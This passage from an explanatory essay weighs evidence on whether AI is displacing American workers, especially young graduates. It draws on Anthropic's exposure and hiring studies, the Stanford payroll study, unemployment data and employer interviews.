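Other critics appeal to history. Atkinson (2025), in *No, AI Robots Won’t Take All Our Jobs*, recalled a 2013 Oxford paper that estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk from new technology. Entrepreneur Mark Cuban pointed out that the United States once had more than two million secretaries, and predicted that new companies would raise total employment. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, made a similar case in Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to*. History is good evidence that economies eventually replace lost jobs, but weaker evidence about what happens within five years, or about a technology that may also be able to do the replacement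 jobs.

Rob Atkinson, who heads the think tank ITIF, also argued that the predicted job losses would be small even if they happened. According to ITIF's *Anthropic’s CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), he calculated that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal turnover in the labour market. But in normal turnover, employers replace most of the people who leave, which they don't do when they eliminate a job.

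The labour economist Aaron Sojourner questioned whether 10% growth could coexist with 20% unemployment, telling CNN that it would take a "wildly unprecedented" 30% jump in labour productivity (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller*). His arithmetic is right. If unemployment rises from 4% to 20%, employment falls by a sixth, so each remaining worker must produce about 32% more for output to grow by 10%. In the extreme scenario, productivity rises even more, by about 50%, but over three and a half years.

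Critics have also questioned Amodei's motives, in opposite ways. In 2025, CNN noted that he had cited no research for the 50% figure and compared his warnings to an advertisement, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to threaten millions of jobs. In 2026, TensorFeed argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had an interest in talking about augmentation rather than displacement before selling shares to the public.

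Both incentives are plausible, and they are a good reason not to accept the forecast on Amodei's authority. But they don't show that the forecast is wrong, because a seller can profit from a true warning as well as a false one. Together, the two charges can explain alarm and reassurance equally well, so they don't help decide which is justified. The 2026 charge also fits his record poorly, because a month after his softer remarks in May he was again warning of significant and lasting job loss.

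## What has happened to jobs since the warning?

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, eighteen months after Amodei's interview and far below the 10–20% he had warned of. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the rate, described it as little changed from October, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than a month earlier.

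The unemployment rate makes the labour market look healthier than it is. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that analysts had expected about 90,000 new jobs. Unemployment fell by a tenth of a point because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. This could hide some displacement, but not very much. The labour force is roughly 170 million, so counting the whole missing million as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 4.6%.

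Recent graduates are closer to the group Amodei was worried about. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* defines them as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, but fell to 5.2% in the third quarter, the lowest in more than a year, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Underemployment, the share working in jobs that don't usually require a degree, rose slightly to 42.5%, though some of these jobs pay well or lead to better ones.

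### Anthropic's March 2026 study

None of these figures isolates AI's effect on hiring. Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, tried to do so in an analysis the company published in March 2026. They compared occupations in which Claude already does much of the work with occupations in which it does none.

Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, observed exposure, starts from the tasks of about 800 occupations in O*NET. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory double the speed of doing it and if Claude's records contain enough work-related use for that task. The estimates of what a model could speed up come from Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. Massenkoff and McCrory gave fully automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight, then averaged the results for each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

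Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week entering data, which Claude can do alone; 30% drafting letters with Claude's help; and 30% dealing with visitors. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 55%.

Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposure. Exposure was far below what models could do in theory: Claude covered 33% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, against a theoretical 94%. For example, a model could speed up authorising prescription refills, but that task never appeared in Claude's records. Legal limits, specialised software and the need for human checks can keep use below what is technically possible.

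The half weight for augmentation is a judgement, not an estimate of its effect on jobs. Some evidence suggests the measure is informative, because the Bureau's projections of job growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. Theoretical exposure alone shows no such relationship. But the Bureau's projections are forecasts, so the match doesn't prove that exposure predicts actual job losses.

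Massenkoff and McCrory then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to check whether the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had widened since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A shock that hits both groups equally cancels out in this comparison. The exposed group's unemployment had risen slightly relative to the other group's, but this increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

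However, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average than the unexposed, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who more often had to work in person. An ordinary downturn could therefore widen or narrow the unemployment gap even if AI had no effect.

The method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. In a quarter of the labour force, that is roughly 400,000 people, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. The method would detect anything close to Amodei's forecast. If employers laid off the most exposed tenth of all workers, unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in the exposed quarter and from 4% to 13% overall. Even a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, with the exposed group's rate doubling to 6%, should be visible.

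Comparing unemployment in the two groups could miss job losses that spread from one to the other. If laid-off office workers stopped eating out and restaurants then dismissed their cooks, unemployment would rise in both groups and the gap between them might barely change. But the national rate would then rise too, and it has not.

### Why slower hiring can escape the unemployment figures

The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate looking for a first job has no last job, so she isn't counted in any occupation's unemployment rate. If she takes bar work, she counts as employed, and if she goes back to university and stops looking, she leaves the labour force. An accounting firm could stop hiring juniors without adding anyone to the count of unemployed accountants.

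Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also followed people aged 22 to 25 from one month to the next and counted how many started a new job. About 2% a month started jobs in unexposed occupations, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024. The rate for the most exposed occupations was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

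The result is only just statistically significant, and people often misreport job changes in surveys. The young people who were not hired may have stayed in jobs they already had, found work elsewhere or continued studying. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of these figures on 8 March because it had reversed the labels for the two groups.

A fall in hiring reduces the number of jobs gradually. If people leave junior posts at the usual rate while 14% fewer are hired, the number of juniors falls until it is also about 14% lower. Employers could likewise eliminate half of entry-level jobs without laying anyone off, but they would have to cut hiring by at least half and keep it that low while existing juniors moved on.

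### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses a larger dataset and gives stronger evidence of a problem for young workers. Its monthly records come from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms up to September 2025.

The Stanford researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to workers of the same age in the least exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to each firm. The actual number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of older workers in them rose by 6–9%.

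They also used Claude data to separate occupations where AI mostly automates tasks from those where it mostly augments them. Young people's employment fell in the first group and grew where use was most augmentative. This is the best evidence so far that the Index's distinction matters for jobs. The overall augmentation share still can't show that junior jobs are safe, because an economy-wide average of 52% could include some occupations that are cutting junior staff and others that are hiring them. The two groups of occupations may also differ in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that automation caused the decline.

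Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends between exposed and unexposed workers, possibly because employers find it easier to hire fewer people than to cut salaries. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment is higher when pay adjusts slowly, so this finding is a reason to take the scenario's higher unemployment figures seriously.

### Is AI the cause?

Young people could be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Higher interest rates, for example, may have hurt the kinds of firms that employ many junior programmers. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed workers within the same firm at the same time, so that a firm-wide hiring freeze would affect both. The decline remained, as it did when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. These checks would still not account for a firm that responded to higher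 borrowing costs by cutting its junior developers first.

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, blames a general lack of hiring. Its *Class of 2026* points out that hiring is weak across industries, and that the information sector, often cited as highly exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. Weak hiring is a good explanation for why graduates in general have trouble finding work, but it explains the Stanford result less well, because that result is a difference between occupations and not a decline in all of them.

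Another possible cause is remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train beginners. Researchers at the New York Fed attributed 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025. If the estimate is right, remote work caused about 0.4 percentage points of the 0.6-point rise, leaving about 0.2 points for AI and everything else.

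The most recent test found no sign of an effect from AI either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. It did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations where remote work was more available.

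Fairlie and Wu also repeated the analysis with people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployed. Including them added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. So graduates who have stopped searching probably don't explain why unemployment looks normal. Graduates who have settled for other work could still be part of the explanation, because they count as employed.

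These results are compatible with the Stanford study. Employment of young people in programming and customer service can fall without raising their unemployment if they find work in less exposed occupations. The timing is harder to reconcile, because the Stanford decline began in late 2022 and early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, while Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which workplace AI use was widespread enough to have a detectable effect. If they are right, something other than AI probably started the decline, even if AI has since added to it.

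The Budget Lab at Yale tracks changes in the mix of occupations, which should shift if AI is restructuring the economy. According to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary, the lab found in October 2025 that changes had so far been unremarkable. This is evidence against large-scale displacement, but occupational totals can hide what happens to beginners. If a firm replaces a junior accountant who leaves with an experienced one, the number of accountants stays the same.

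Hiring of young people into occupations exposed to AI has probably declined modestly, but the evidence is much less clear about how much of that decline AI caused.

### What employers report

McCrory reached a similar conclusion about the whole economy in his July 2026 essay, which draws on 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. Unemployment was then at a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. Amodei had agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet, so the essay doesn't directly contradict him. But his forecast still depends on a sharp change from what Anthropic's own economists can measure.

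Interviews with employers suggest how such a change might begin. For the study it published in November 2026, Anthropic held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned.

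One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it deployed an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query databases themselves.

This closely resembles the start of the sequence Axios described in 2025, in which hiring falls well before any layoffs. But companies could also reduce hiring without going on to lay anyone off, especially if their sales grow enough to keep everyone busy.

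The interviews are weak evidence of how common any of this is. Faisal (2026) noted in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic selected the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. All of them were also Anthropic's customers. A manager's account of how many people the company would have hired without AI is hard to check, too. But American job figures would miss some of the losses. Faisal reported that contractors, particularly those abroad, were among the first to lose work.

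### Anthropic's own workforce

Anthropic's economists have also studied their own employer, which uses AI unusually heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that juniors made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires than before. Their share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Advertised junior positions dropped sharply after December 2025.

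In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Hiring managers now put more weight on independence and judgement, and less on technical knowledge. Claude increasingly does the routine coding and debugging that used to be typical work for beginners.

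But Anthropic had tripled in size in a year, to more than 3,500 employees, and its number of technical jobs was still growing. If its technical staff also tripled, a group of 100 with 21 juniors became a group of 300 with 42, so the number of juniors doubled even as their share fell. Similarly, if total hires tripled from 100 to 300 while the junior share fell from 27% to 9%, the number of juniors hired would stay at 27. Promotions could also have reduced the junior share of staff without any change in recruitment.

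In a company that wasn't growing, the same shift would be much more harmful. If it hired 100 technical workers each year, junior openings would fall from 27 to 9. Anthropic could also offer existing staff other work. In spring 2026, one of its product design teams handed the writing of short website text to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude. A company with flat sales might have had no new work for them.

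Other figures in the study are harder to translate into jobs. By August, agents directed by employees had logged six times as many working hours as the employees, and software engineers were submitting five times as many code changes as six months earlier. But an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, and more code changes don't necessarily mean a better product. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), an outside commentary, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

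The agents also depended heavily on people. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, waiting for a human took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Even non-technical employees would have needed about half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This supports Amodei's remark in May that the human part of a job expands when AI does the rest. At Anthropic, though, that part is largely directing and checking work, which favors people with experience.

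Anthropic's experience shows that a company can use AI heavily and still hire rapidly, and that beginners can lose out while total employment grows. But it is only one company, so we can't tell from it how often this will happen elsewhere. Anthropic makes the technology, has grown very fast, and can attract experienced engineers from other firms. Most employers have none of these advantages, and they couldn't all switch to hiring experienced staff at once, because some employers have to give people their first jobs.
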